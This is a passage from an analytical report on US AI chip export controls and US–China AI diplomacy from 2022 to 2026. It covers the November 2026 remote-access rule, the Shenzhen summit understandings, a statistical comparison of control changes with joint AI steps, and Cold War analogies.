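BIS may also have had its own reasons for saying who wrote the rule. Commerce and the Treasury had been arguing over chip policy, and the sentence in the press release may have been meant to give the Treasury the credit or the blame. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing it and that it could help the department answer criticism. Both accounts could be true if Commerce had a draft that the Treasury and the White House then took over. After the summit, Bessent played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

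The criticism had grown much stronger that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule, amid questions about the diversion of the company's chips. US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, and Singapore is one of the five countries that now need licences. Morrison Foerster says the rule came amid worldwide attention to diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight. If the administration expected Congress to ask why it had left a gap open, it had a strong reason to close it before the hearings started.

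The scandal can explain when the rule was issued but not much of what it says. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, and officials are unlikely to have drafted it in a week. BIS had already warned data-centre companies about training models for Chinese customers in May 2025, and Wiley and The Information both call the rule "long-awaited". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it on the day of its release and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years", according to the committee. Most likely the government was already preparing a rule, and the scandal made further delay too damaging.

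### Beijing's response

China objected the next day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said such practices went against the common understandings the two sides had reached, and that China would take "necessary" steps to protect its interests.

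Chinese spokesmen routinely accuse Washington of abusing export controls, so Guo's complaint about common understandings is more serious than the rest. He was suggesting that the United States had gone back on an understanding with China. But he did not say which one or what China would do about it, and Xinhua's report of his remarks includes no threat to the summit or the AI talks. Two days later Xi told Trump that relations had been generally stable and positive.

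It is unclear whether Beijing had carried out its threat by early December. It had not used its best-known means of retaliation, and the mineral controls it had suspended under the trade truce remained suspended. China had imposed its earlier restrictions one to fourteen days after the American moves that preceded them, so a response on the same schedule would have come by the end of November.

Smaller countermeasures are harder to rule out. Without publishing anything, Chinese officials could slow rare-earth licences or tell companies to avoid an American supplier. Beijing may also have been waiting for the leaders' next meeting, in mid-December, or for the first licence decisions before retaliating. A record of export-control moves should list China's response as a protest that included a threat, and leave open whether countermeasures followed.

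### What the leaders agreed on AI

The American account comes mainly from two television interviews. Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi had discussed "SI" and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance. When asked, in effect, what "minimum" meant, he said they had not gone into the definition. SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", a term the government uses in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order cited in a footnote to the chip rule. The leaders may therefore have discussed AI in general rather than machines far more capable than people.

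Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

The two versions differ greatly. A rule for "any" military decision would cover a ship's defences when they fire automatically at an incoming missile, while a rule for major operations would not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who watches a screen and can intervene. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted nine days after the summit that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

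The Chinese account mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is consistent with what Bessent said, since human control of AI in general would include military AI. But Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal, while the agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

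According to Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", in that order. That list makes AI sound more like an area of business than a danger to contain. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism.

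Each government may have reported the part that suited it. Bessent had a reason to present the military understanding as an achievement of the trip, and Beijing may not want to discuss its armed forces in public. But the leaders were able to publish an agreed text when they had one. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). EconoTimes noted that their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement, but it gave outsiders a text to check, unlike Trump's and Bessent's remarks about AI.

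At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump also promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", although with "some bad elements", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). These remarks can be reconciled with his support for minimum guardrails, because he could reject worldwide rules and still accept a few restrictions agreed with China alone. But they suggest that any guardrails he accepted would be light.

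Trump's earlier statements are a reason not to read too much into either remark, because he had dismissed AI guardrails eight weeks before he said he favoured them. On 24 September, before his previous meeting with Xi, he said that both countries wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Within two days, the White House had announced a regular dialogue on AI with Beijing (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

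The table places each outcome on the scale of cooperative limits. The confidence rating applies to the placing.

| Outcome | Source of the account | Place on the scale | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump | Talks, because nobody has defined a restriction | High |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | Shared principle if Beijing confirms it; for now, one government's report of one | Low to medium |
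| Coordination on AI safety risks, and human control of AI | Xinhua, as Xi's proposal | Talks | Medium |
| Opposition to "globalist regulation" | Trump's speech | None; it is one government's position | High |

The military understanding is the most substantial result. It would go beyond the November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is less firmly established, because only one government has described it, whereas both announced the earlier principle. The two sides gave up nothing they are known to have wanted, and they cannot check what each other does.

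### Three readings of the same week

On the first reading, the two governments keep chips and AI safety apart. If so, we would expect AI talks to go ahead after the US tightens chip controls, and officials to avoid asking for concessions on one in return for the other. That is broadly what happened. A week before the summit, Bessent said the countries would go on competing over AI but must work together to reduce its risks, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Xi told Trump that they should constructively manage any disagreements they could not yet resolve, according to Xinhua's Chinese report.

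The weakness of this reading is that the AI commitments were so easy to make. Beijing had long supported human control and had little reason to withhold a general statement about it, so the week did not show whether Beijing would keep the issues apart when more was at stake. Bessent's remarks suggest where the issues might conflict. He said in the same interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that believes this can agree that humans should supervise weapons, but would find it hard to accept a limit on training.

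On the second reading, Washington tightened the controls to gain leverage. The timing and the Treasury's authorship fit this reading. After the H20 restriction of April 2025 ended, Bessent also described it as a negotiating chip. The new rule gives Washington things to trade, since BIS can approve or refuse licences case by case, and the deadline for existing customers comes after both the mid-December meeting and the end of the trade truce on 10 January.

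But a government that wants to bargain usually says, at least in private, what it would accept in return. No American official is known to have offered to relax the rule, and the United States let it take effect on the day of the summit instead of postponing it as a concession. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. If Washington did want leverage, it more probably wanted it over trade than over AI, because the tariff cuts and the truce were still under negotiation, whereas the AI understandings required almost nothing of Beijing.

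The third reading, that the scandal set the timing, has the most direct support. It explains why the rule came within about a week of Huang's resignation, as well as the quarrel between departments, the odd sentence about authorship and the choice of countries that officials associate with diversion. It also fits Beijing's behaviour, since Chinese officials follow American politics closely and may have concluded that the rule was not aimed at the summit. Its main weakness is that the approaching summit could also explain the timing. Officials who had waited many months for the rule might have wanted it out before Trump could promise Xi not to issue it.

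These explanations can overlap. A domestic scandal probably determined when Washington issued a rule it already wanted, and both governments then probably chose not to let the rule disrupt talks in which neither was conceding much. Confidence in the first claim is moderate to high, and in the second moderate. Leverage may have been a secondary motive, particularly for the Treasury, but there is little evidence that anyone used the rule to obtain commitments on AI.

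On this account, the rule should hardly change an observer's estimate of the prospects for limits on AI. The rule was an unreliable indicator of relations because Washington's internal politics determined its timing, and the summit results were too modest to show that serious limits can survive tighter export controls. The week's events are evidence against the claim that any tightening will stop the two governments from talking about AI.

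### What evidence would decide between them

Dated drafts of the rule would be the most useful evidence of how much the scandal explains. It explains much less if officials had a nearly final text and a release date before the questions about Nvidia became public, and more if the draft had been unused for months. Congress would have good reason to request these records and could obtain them in an investigation.

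Notes of what American negotiators told their Chinese counterparts would help show whether the rule is leverage, but they are unlikely to become public soon. Washington's handling of the rule is easier to observe. A delay, a higher threshold or a batch of licences announced alongside a Chinese concession would support the view that the rule is leverage. That view becomes less plausible if BIS simply applies the rule through the 17 February deadline while trade talks continue. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the tariff cuts and the fate of the truce appeared likely to come up.

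Whether chip controls and AI talks are really separate issues can be tested only if a serious dispute over chips coincides with a more demanding AI commitment. If Beijing cancelled a meeting on AI in protest at a refused licence, or demanded access to chips before confirming the military understanding, that would be evidence that it links the two. If it instead retaliated against the rule by restricting mineral exports or acting against American companies, but still sent officials to discuss AI, the case for separation would be much stronger than it was after Shenzhen. A Chinese statement repeating Bessent's wording on military decisions would not establish Beijing's motive, but it would confirm that both governments accept a principle previously reported only by the American side.

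## How changes in the controls compare with the record of US–China talks on AI

The week of the Shenzhen summit is only one case. Between October 2022 and early December 2026, Washington made eleven main changes to its chip controls, and the two governments took six joint steps on AI. If looser controls were a sign of better prospects for limits on AI, the joint steps would tend to come near loosenings. Most came near tightenings, though no more often than would be expected by chance.

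### The talks under Biden

When BIS issued its first AI chip rule in October 2022, about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US and Chinese governments were not discussing AI. Beijing had also broken off military and climate talks that August, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. BIS had tightened the chip controls 29 days earlier. According to Reuters, American officials had warned Beijing about the new rule in advance to steady relations. Chinese officials therefore probably expected the rule as they prepared for the meeting.

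The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that US policies were not up for negotiation, and at the meeting they raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides made no joint commitment, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May, an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to make this commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. The agreement is a shared principle, and the two governments have not both confirmed any later US–China step on AI that ranks as high on the scale. It required little of either country, because neither was known to want AI to make such decisions. Sixteen days after the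 agreement, BIS restricted exports of memory and chipmaking tools.

### The gap in 2025

The second Trump administration held no AI talks with China in 2025. Its officials met their Chinese counterparts often, but mainly about trade. In May the two sides agreed to cut tariffs at a meeting in Geneva, where the two governments had met about AI about a year earlier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) called the result the first joint statement on trade with China in many years.

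AI came up briefly at the Busan summit that October. By the Chinese account, Xi named it among several areas in which the two countries could cooperate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments only on other subjects, including fentanyl, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. The two leaders did not arrange a meeting on AI.

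Eighteen months passed between the Lima statement and the next joint step. The US made eight of its eleven changes to the controls in that time, including all four loosenings, so this gap strongly affects any comparison between tightenings and loosenings.

### The relaunch in May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI around their Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026, though the evidence is thinner than for the earlier steps. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two months later, Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported that the governments had agreed to the talks but had announced few details. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*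 (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

The main stimulus for talks seems to have been Mythos, an AI model unusually good at cyberattacks, which Anthropic had given to a limited group of users in April. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from DigiChina at Stanford University, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access, and then began to worry that such systems could leave Chinese networks exposed. Former American officials also saw a national interest in talking. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue gives Washington "visibility" into where Chinese AI is going.

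Chip policy had been fairly quiet for four months. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute, noted that neither government announced new export controls or tariffs at the summit. But the leaders had not settled their differences over the controls. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the summit was mainly meant to renew the Busan pledge against major escalation, particularly through controls on chips and minerals, but did not appear to have done so. In July, while officials were planning the AI talks, Chinese state media and commentators were predicting that Washington would tighten its AI controls further, according to Asia Times, but Beijing went ahead with the talks.

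### The incident channel of September 2026

Neither government wanted to slow AI down. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that the Trump administration had flatly rejected appeals from AI companies to pace development, and that China's foreign ministry responded to the same appeals by warning against "fear-mongering". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks", and that he expected the talks to cover both models with public weights and models with secret weights.

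Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Their agenda also included trade and rare earths, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent presented the proposal as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

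It accepted within a week. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the channel alongside a new AI Dialogue for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, and gives November as the date of the next exchange. The list does not say how quickly a government must report an incident. It also does not define an incident, so a government that wanted to hide an accident could argue that it was not serious enough to report.

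The channel's rating as information exchange on the scale is well established because both governments published the commitment. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, likewise judged that the leaders ended the summit without a formal AI agreement.

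Two other statements from that week sound more ambitious. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That would be a shared principle if the governments had named a use they would both give up, but Wang did not name one. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list issued the same day uses "AI" throughout. This small mismatch is a reason to check American accounts of what the leaders agreed against Chinese ones.

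In November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. This would also be information exchange unless the governments made any of the tests compulsory.

### Washington's exclusion of chips from the September talks

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who took part in the New York meeting, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were outside the talks. Stanciuc described these controls as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Greer repeated the point on 25 September, calling the best American chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and saying that conversations about them were "not really happening in these negotiations" (The Straits Times, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*, 2026).

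American officials also refused to negotiate over their technology policies in Geneva in 2024, so both administrations have taken this position. Many members of Congress object to bargaining over security controls, which gave Greer a reason to stress the position in public. Bessent's contradictory accounts of the H20 also show that such denials can be unreliable. But nothing in the published results contradicts Greer. The Chinese list puts trade and AI under separate headings and does not mention chips.

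China agreed to the incident channel even though the United States had refused to discuss the controls. China therefore does not insist on better access to chips before exchanging information about AI. It might still insist on that access before accepting a limit that required it to give something up.

### Eleven moves and six steps

The table pairs each main change in the controls with any joint step on AI that came within 90 days before or after it. A step counts if the two governments met specifically about AI or agreed on something about it. The New York talks and the Washington summit count as one step because they produced the same result. International declarations do not count, even those both countries signed, such as the one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

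Two entries depend on judgement. The AI diffusion rule hardly changed direct sales to China, but January 2025 still counts as a tightening because BIS also made it harder that month for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. The May 2025 decision to drop the diffusion rule counts as a loosening only because it removed planned caps on third countries.

| Control move | Direction | AI steps within 90 days | Place on the scale | Other steps within 180 days |
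|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first AI chip rule | Tightening | None | – | None |
| 17 October 2023: revised chip and tool rules | Tightening | Woodside agreement to hold talks, 29 days after | Talks | None |
| 2 December 2024: memory and tool rules | Tightening | Nuclear statement, 16 days before | Shared principle | None |
| 13 January 2025: AI diffusion rule and stricter checks by foundries | Tightening | Nuclear statement, 58 days before | Shared principle | None |
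| 9 April 2025: H20 licence requirement | Tightening | None | – | Nuclear statement, 144 days before |
| 13 May 2025: decision to drop the diffusion rule | Loosening | None | – | Nuclear statement, 178 days before |
| 14 July 2025: assurance of H20 licences | Loosening | None | – | None |
| 29 September 2025: affiliates rule | Tightening | None | – | None |
| 10 November 2025: suspension of the affiliates rule | Loosening | None | – | None |
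| 8 December 2025 to 15 January 2026: H200 announcement and rule | Loosening | None | – | Agreement to restart talks, 120 days after the rule |
| 31 May 2026: guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad | Clarification | Not counted | – | Not counted |
| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | Tightening | Incident channel, 51 days before; Shenzhen understandings, 3 days after | Information exchange; talks, or a shared principle if Beijing confirms it | None |

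The table omits the Geneva meeting because it came 210 days after one tightening and 202 days before the next. The May 2026 guidance came 16 days after the Beijing summit ended, so mistaking it for a tightening would add another apparent case of a tightening close to an AI step.

The next table counts how many of the seven tightenings and four loosenings had an AI step close to them in time. Each row is a two-by-two count, and the last two rows include only steps that came after the change in controls.

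| Window | Tightening, AI step | Tightening, no AI step | Loosening, AI step | Loosening, no AI step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days before or after | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 180 days before or after | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 days after only | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 180 days after only | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

On the simple reading, loosenings should be more likely than tightenings to have an AI step nearby. In the 90-day count, four of the seven tightenings had an AI step nearby and none of the four loosenings did. The difference is smaller in the 180-day count and almost disappears in the last row, where steps followed two of the seven tightenings and one of the four loosenings.

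### What the counts can show

The timing of the tightenings is not evidence that they help AI talks, because AI steps were common enough that many dates fall near one by chance. Of the 1,521 days from 7 October 2022 to 5 December 2026, 838 (55 per cent) were within 90 days of a step. At that rate, about four of seven randomly chosen dates would have a step nearby, which is the number found for tightenings. With a 180-day window, the share rises to 73 per cent and the expected number to about five, again matching the number found.

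None of the four loosenings came within 90 days of a US–China step on AI. That looks low, since about two of four random dates would. But all the loosenings came between May 2025 and January 2026, when the two governments were not holding AI talks, so they amount to little more than one observation. Even if the 11 moves were independent, they would be too few to show that loosenings differ from tightenings. Four of the 11 had an AI step nearby, and all four were tightenings, which would happen by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

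The changes in the controls are far from independent of one another. With a 90-day window, the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons counts towards two tightenings. Three of the four loosenings reversed a recent tightening. Washington decided to drop the diffusion rule after 120 days, promised licences for the H20 after 96 days and suspended the affiliates rule after 42 days. Each tightening and its reversal are closer to one episode of pressure and retreat than to two separate tests of how controls affect AI talks.

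Small changes in method also alter the results. The May 2025 loosening falls within the 180-day limit for a nearby AI step by only two days. The Beijing summit came 186 days after the suspension of the affiliates rule, six days too late to count. If we exclude Shenzhen because the two governments described its results so differently, only one tightening was followed by an AI step.

The choice of moves matters too. The table leaves out three narrower restrictions:

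- On 7 May 2024, a week before the Geneva talks, Washington revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei.
- In November 2024, days before the Lima statement, it ordered the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.
- In late May 2025 it restricted chip-design software, with no AI step within 180 days.

Adding them would raise the 90-day count for tightenings from four of seven to six of ten. They strengthen the evidence that officials keep talking after a tightening, but they do not show that the tightening affected the talks.

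A step in the AI talks is better evidence that the controls influenced the talks if it follows a change in the controls than if it comes before one. But both times a step came within 90 days after a tightening, officials had already begun preparing a summit when BIS issued the rule. Three of the six AI steps took place when the leaders met around the annual Asia-Pacific summit in mid-November, and BIS issued four of the seven tightenings between early October and early December. Some steps and tightenings would therefore have fallen close together even if neither influenced the other.

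Changes of administration make the comparison harder still. Biden made four of the moves and agreed three of the AI steps with Xi, but all four moves were tightenings, so we cannot compare tightenings with loosenings under him. In his second term, Trump made three tightenings and four loosenings, and agreed the other three AI steps. If we count only steps from that term, one of the three tightenings and none of the four loosenings had an AI step within 90 days. Within 180 days, one of the three tightenings and one of the four loosenings did.

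Combining the Biden and Trump records mixes the effect of chip policy with differences in what each president wanted from China. Biden's officials sought AI talks while they built up the controls. In 2025 Trump's officials focused on tariffs and minerals, and became interested in AI talks only after Mythos had alarmed both governments. Each of these facts explains more of the record than whether the latest chip rule tightened or loosened the controls.

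The United States and China have taken joint steps on AI within months of a tightening of controls, so a tightening does not always prevent them. It may still have a smaller effect. The Geneva talks, for example, might have led to a second round if Washington had not been restricting Chinese AI, and a count of meetings that took place leaves out any that controls prevented. The counts also provide no evidence of what would happen to a verified binding limit, because the two governments have not come close to agreeing on one.

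### Talks that China did suspend

As of early December 2026, Beijing is not known to have cancelled an AI meeting in protest at a chip control. We might expect it to have done so if the controls seriously threatened AI cooperation. China complained about the controls at Geneva but did not walk out, and Xi discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen despite the remote-access rule.

Beijing has suspended security talks over other disputes. American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control, less than three weeks after BIS had tightened the chip controls. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said that it had stopped discussing another round. The chip controls were tighter than they had been two years earlier, but the ministry gave continued US arms sales to Taiwan as its reason. Beijing had also broken off talks over Taiwan in August 2022.

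Four months after the suspension, Xi agreed to the statement on AI and nuclear weapons, although the wider nuclear talks had not resumed. Beijing may have found a one-sentence statement easier to accept than talks in which American officials would ask about China's growing nuclear arsenal.

These cases suggest that arms sales to Taiwan are a better warning sign for AI talks than chip controls are. This conclusion warrants moderate confidence, since China has had few AI meetings to cancel. Chinese officials can also show displeasure by delaying a second meeting or sending less senior people, and outsiders could easily miss either.

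### Technology controls and arms treaties in the Cold War

The Cold War record is longer than the US–China one and includes binding limits. From about 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. The relationship between those restrictions and nuclear arms control differed across three episodes.

The SALT I agreements of May 1972 fit the simple reading best. They capped both sides' long-range missile launchers and restricted their missile defences. Congress had relaxed American export law in 1969, and in 1972 Washington approved the sale of precision machines for grinding ball bearings, which critics later blamed for improving Soviet missile guidance. The looser controls and the agreements were both part of a broader improvement in relations, although CoCom kept its core restrictions.

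SALT II would have set further limits on long-range missiles and bombers. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS in protest at trials of dissidents, yet he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty eleven months later. In early January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty and announced a halt to high-technology sales. The Senate never held the vote. The invasion had caused both of Carter's decisions, though an observer who saw only those decisions might have thought that the tighter controls had stopped the treaty.

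The INF Treaty is the hardest case for the view that conflict over export controls means poor prospects for arms limits. In 1987 it became public that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom export rules by supplying the Soviet Union with advanced milling machines and their controls, which could make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban imports from both companies. That December President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its missile sites to verify compliance.

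The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in November 1983 because NATO was deploying new American missiles in Europe. The dispute that stopped the talks was about weapons rather than technology exports, as it was with China and Taiwan in 2024.

The comparison is limited because controls on Western technology stayed strict for almost the whole Cold War and so varied much less than chip controls have since 2022. The Soviet Union could also build the missiles covered by the INF Treaty without Western machine tools, whereas the chips that Washington controls are the main input to the AI systems that a US–China limit would cover. A Chinese government could reasonably fear that a limit would lock in its chip shortage, but Gorbachev had no comparable reason to worry about machine tools when he gave up the missiles.

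## What tightening and loosening do to trust and bargaining

Whether chip controls help or harm the prospects for limits on AI depends in large part on how they affect the two governments' thinking, and the dates alone cannot settle the question. Some analysts argue that tightening destroys trust. Others argue that it gives Washington leverage, which it could trade for limits or use to force Beijing to accept them. A third group thinks the two governments can deal with shared dangers whatever happens with chip controls. Each argument is stronger for some kinds of agreement than for others.

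### Trust: whether safety proposals look like containment

The trust argument has three premises:

- Beijing believes that Washington uses the controls to hold China back.
- This belief makes Beijing suspicious of American proposals on AI safety.
- The suspicion prevents agreements that Beijing would otherwise accept.

There is good evidence that Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that the Biden administration targeted "the entire process by which China's frontier AI capability is generated". BIS justifies the controls by pointing to weapons and surveillance, but it also cited China's goal of leading the world in AI, and some American supporters of the controls openly want to slow China down. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security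 Council, calls for controls that widen the American lead as far as possible in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

The suspicion extends to safety proposals. In August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, set out terms for the coming AI talks. It said that American "control" meant making China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also demanded proof that the same safety and audit rules applied to American companies. Cai had written in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by Washington alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

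But chip controls are only one source of this suspicion, and loosening them would leave the others in place. The complaints Bloomberg reported were mostly about Anthropic's handling of user data and Washington's failure to regulate its own companies. Chinese distrust of arms control is also much older than the chip rules. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, mentioned in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had needed to build nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

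The claim that suspicion prevents agreements is the weakest part of the argument, because China took all six joint steps on AI while the controls were in force. Beijing protested against American restrictions in Geneva in 2024 but still called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that talks need mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

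In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a more modest claim that is easier to test: cooperation is possible despite the distrust, but it would help if governments avoided new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington did the opposite in November 2026, and Xi still discussed AI with Trump three days later.

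Distrust could make talks less useful, however, even if both sides keep attending. McGuire says that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the same mismatch and says that it pulled the discussion towards politics and trade. If Beijing chose diplomats because it was angry about chips, the controls did some harm that wouldn't show up in a count of meetings. McGuire's explanation is that Beijing uses safety talks to seek American technology, and the choice of delegates is consistent with both explanations.

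Distrust is likely to matter most for a verified limit. Inspectors could check whether the United States was obeying a cap on AI training, but not whether it had proposed the cap to keep China behind. A government that suspects that motive has reason to refuse even a cap it could verify perfectly.

Loosening probably restores less trust than tightening destroys. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, said of Washington, "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses." Officials who share that view would treat a loosening as temporary.

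### Leverage: buying limits or forcing them

Washington could use chip controls as leverage in two ways. It could offer to relax them if Beijing accepts limits on AI, or it could keep tightening them until Beijing prefers limits to falling further behind.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The Wire China notes that he had used a New York Times article to call for an AI safety agreement like those the United States and the Soviet Union reached on nuclear weapons. Mallaby also argues that the controls have failed to stop China from building powerful AI. If he is right, Washington would lose less by giving them up, but Beijing would also have less reason to make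 concessions to get them removed. His proposal works best if the controls hinder China but don't stop it from building powerful AI.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more formal design, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state unless a new international agency had found that state compliant with its safeguards. A country would keep its access as long as it complied, so chips would be a continuing benefit of membership rather than a one-off reward. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, had already described a group in the American debate that wanted to use AI exports as "a bargaining tool", and said the group's supporters included promoters of international safety standards.

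McGuire prefers pressure, arguing that Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He expects that Beijing would negotiate for even modest constraints on American AI if the gap were wide and growing. He would keep the controls out of the talks, tightening them without offering to relax them later. Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual agreement to slow AI development. They think China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

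Pressure that lengthens the American lead also gives the United States less reason to limit itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were ahead. In September he said that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) suggests that the United States can slow its own development only if China slows in parallel. But if export controls could slow China enough, Washington would have less need for a Chinese promise to slow down.

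Beall sees evidence that pressure works. He says the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, whereas in 2026 his Chinese contacts complained about export controls and then asked to discuss managing risk. But BIS had already imposed two major rounds of chip controls before Geneva, so the alarm over Mythos better explains the change.

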